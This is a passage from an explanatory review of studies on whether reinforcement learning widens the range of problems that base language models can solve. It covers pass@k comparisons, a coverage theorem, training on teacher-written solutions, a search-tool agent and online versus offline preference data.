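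These thresholds measure reliability, but a learner can use success rates far below 20 per cent. The low end of the curve is therefore the relevant part for coverage, as long as the correct answers there come from sound reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. When only answers counted, a 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, given enough attempts. When reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and training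 did not improve results on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The hand-checked samples are tiny, and an 8-billion-parameter judge makes mistakes, so the conflict over AIME remains unresolved. But guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by accident.

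### When training widens coverage

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems, then drew 1,024 responses to each test problem. BoxNet is a reasoning task on which the base models rarely succeed.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@1024, before | Pass@1024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
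| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Qwen's AIME results depend on four questions. After training, the model no longer solved two questions from 2024 that the base model had answered correctly in 1,024 attempts each, one three times and the other once. It did solve two questions from 2025 that the base model never had, one 24 times and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate p = 0.5 for each year, so neither change is evidence of a trend. However, the question with 24 correct answers is a clear gain on its own, because the trained model's success rate of 2.3 per cent is about eight times the upper limit on the base model's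 rate.

They explain how coverage can move either way by modelling a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. As β approaches zero, training keeps only the strategies favoured on the training problems, in their original proportions. Suppose a workable strategy has base probability 0.0001 on a new problem, and the favoured strategies, including this one, have a total probability of 0.0002. After training, the model chooses the workable strategy half the time. It learns this preference from other problems, so it doesn't need to sample a solution to the new one during training.

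The theorem compares the two models over N attempts, assuming that a workable strategy always leads to a correct answer. Let a be a share of the test problems, and let N be larger than ln(4/a). If a problem's success probability on each attempt is above ln(4/a)/N, the probability that all N attempts fail is less than a/4.

The base model outperforms the trained model by more than a/2 if training removes every workable strategy on at least a share a of the problems and the base model is below the threshold on at most a/4 of all problems. The trained model then fails on at least a share a. The base model fails on less than a/2, because problems below the threshold account for at most a/4 and bad luck accounts for less than another a/4.

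If the base model's success probability is at most 1/(4N) on a share a of the problems, and the trained model's is below the threshold on at most a share a/4, the trained model wins by more than a/4. In N attempts, the base model has at most a one-in-four chance of solving each of those hard problems, so it fails on at least 3a/4 of the test, while the trained model fails on less than a/2. For N = 1,024 and a = 0.1, the threshold is 0.36 per cent and the base model's limit of 1/(4N) is 0.024 per cent.

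The programming results show that training can also remove common strategies. Cheng and colleagues trained a second Qwen model on mathematics and code together. On one problem with up to 100,000 inputs, the base model had succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the inputs first. The trained model never succeeded, because all its programs ran too slowly. On another problem, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 74 after training. In total, the trained model failed on 22 problems that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not, a difference that chance could produce (p ≈ 0.12).

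They also classified the strategies in 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. The base model may still use those strategies occasionally. If it uses a strategy in 5 per cent of its responses, a sample of 16 has a 44 per cent chance of missing it.

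A model that uses tools may gain more from training, since it can learn to combine steps it seldom combined before. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of search, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81.

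Zhai and colleagues interpret this as a real expansion, but it consists of five gains and one loss (exact test, p ≈ 0.22). Questions with two independent searches showed the same five gains and one loss. Mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, showed three gains and three losses.

### Matching a trained model by searching its base

If training mostly makes existing solutions easier to sample, then a good search through the base model's responses should reproduce the gains from training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, tested this with sampling at different settings, tree search and resampling. On MATH500, none of 24 sampling settings let the 7-billion-parameter base model match its trained version when both models were allowed one, two or four attempts. Two settings let it match the trained version with eight attempts each, and 13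 did with sixteen.

They then looked for a rule that predicts how many base attempts match a given number of trained ones:

N_base ≈ c · N_trained^b.

The exponent b was about 0.6 on MATH500 and 1 on GPQA and an instruction-following test. On AIME it was set to 0, which means a fixed number of attempts by the base model. The rule predicted the trained model's score to within 3.4 points on average. But a much simpler baseline, which uses the base model's greedy decoding, was off by 3.7 points, a difference well within the uncertainty.

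The main comparison also stops at 16 attempts. It can show that training makes fairly common solutions more reliable, but it can't detect a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 attempts. When Sun and colleagues extended the budgets to 64, and to 256 for AIME, the average error rose to 5.0 points, and the error on AIME rose to 12.5. They attribute this to the rule's choice of budget rather than to a limit on which solutions the base model can produce.

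The models in all these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which prolonged training widened coverage. The results therefore don't establish a limit for frontier systems.

### Solutions from a stronger model

A learner can also overcome the limits of its own samples by training on another model's. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tried. Reinforcement learning on the same base model's own samples did not produce a gain at every k.

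A few solutions from a teacher model may be enough to get reinforcement learning started. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues drew 256 responses to every training problem to find the ones the model solved rarely or never. They had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of these problems, fine-tuned the model on those solutions, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points.

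This makes sense given how GRPO works. If the teacher's solutions raise the success probability on a problem from 0.0001 to 0.05, the chance that a group of eight answers includes a correct one rises from 0.08 per cent to 34 per cent. The headline comparison both adds the teacher and changes the training problems, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Training a model on another model's solutions can make it worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained both of their models on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B and compared the results with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

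| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ToolUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 14.3% | 14.0% | 29.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 25.2% | 35.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen, borrowed solutions | 63.0% | 48.7% | 18.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma, base | 25.9% | 17.4% | 30.5% | 43.3% |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 28.4% | 21.8% | 30.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemma, borrowed solutions | 31.4% | 23.9% | 8.9% | 9.3% |

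The borrowed solutions helped most on AIME, particularly for Qwen, whose teacher belongs to the same model family. They hurt Gemma on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen on ten of them. These scores are from single attempts, so they don't show wider coverage by themselves. Qwen scored 63 per cent on AIME 2024, which is close to what its base model reached in 64 attempts.

Zhai and colleagues also got disappointing results when they trained a model to imitate 200 expert demonstrations of how to use the search tool. On the questions that needed two searches in sequence, the number solved within 64 attempts fell from 77 to 73. A model trained with reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, and missed only one that the imitating model solved.

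### Preference data from different sources

Studies of preference data vary the source of the compared responses and evaluate the trained model's output. They can't rely on pass@k because chat prompts rarely have a single correct answer.

*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for online methods. It concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained this advantage by itself. Policies trained offline were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that sampling from the current model helped most when the best responses were far from what the base model usually wrote. The theory also predicts the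 largest benefit in this case, provided that the model can reach those responses step by step.

The sampling model can be somewhat out of date. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline DPO with versions that refreshed the sampling model at every step or only periodically, on both checkable mathematics problems and open-ended instructions. Periodic refreshing worked about as well as refreshing at every step, and both did much better than offline training. This fits the theorem of Kim and colleagues, which requires only a few rounds with large batches. HyPO's gains suggest that part of the gap between offline and online training can be closed even without new labels.

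*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compares a model's own samples with a fixed set of preference data and finds that the better choice depends on the model. For Llama 3, the model's own samples were about three times as effective as the fixed data, but for Zephyr they were 0.4 times as effective. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs diverse data and benefits from high-quality samples of its own only later. A related explanation is poor coverage, since a weaker model may seldom write the good responses that a fixed data set contains. The comparison doesn't measure how probable those responses were under either model, so it can't confirm the coverage explanation.

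*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred response matters most, while the quality of the rejected one has a limited effect. If so, a response from another model is useful when it is better than anything the learner would have written for the same prompt. Comparing two of the learner's own poor responses doesn't provide such a response, even if the label is accurate.
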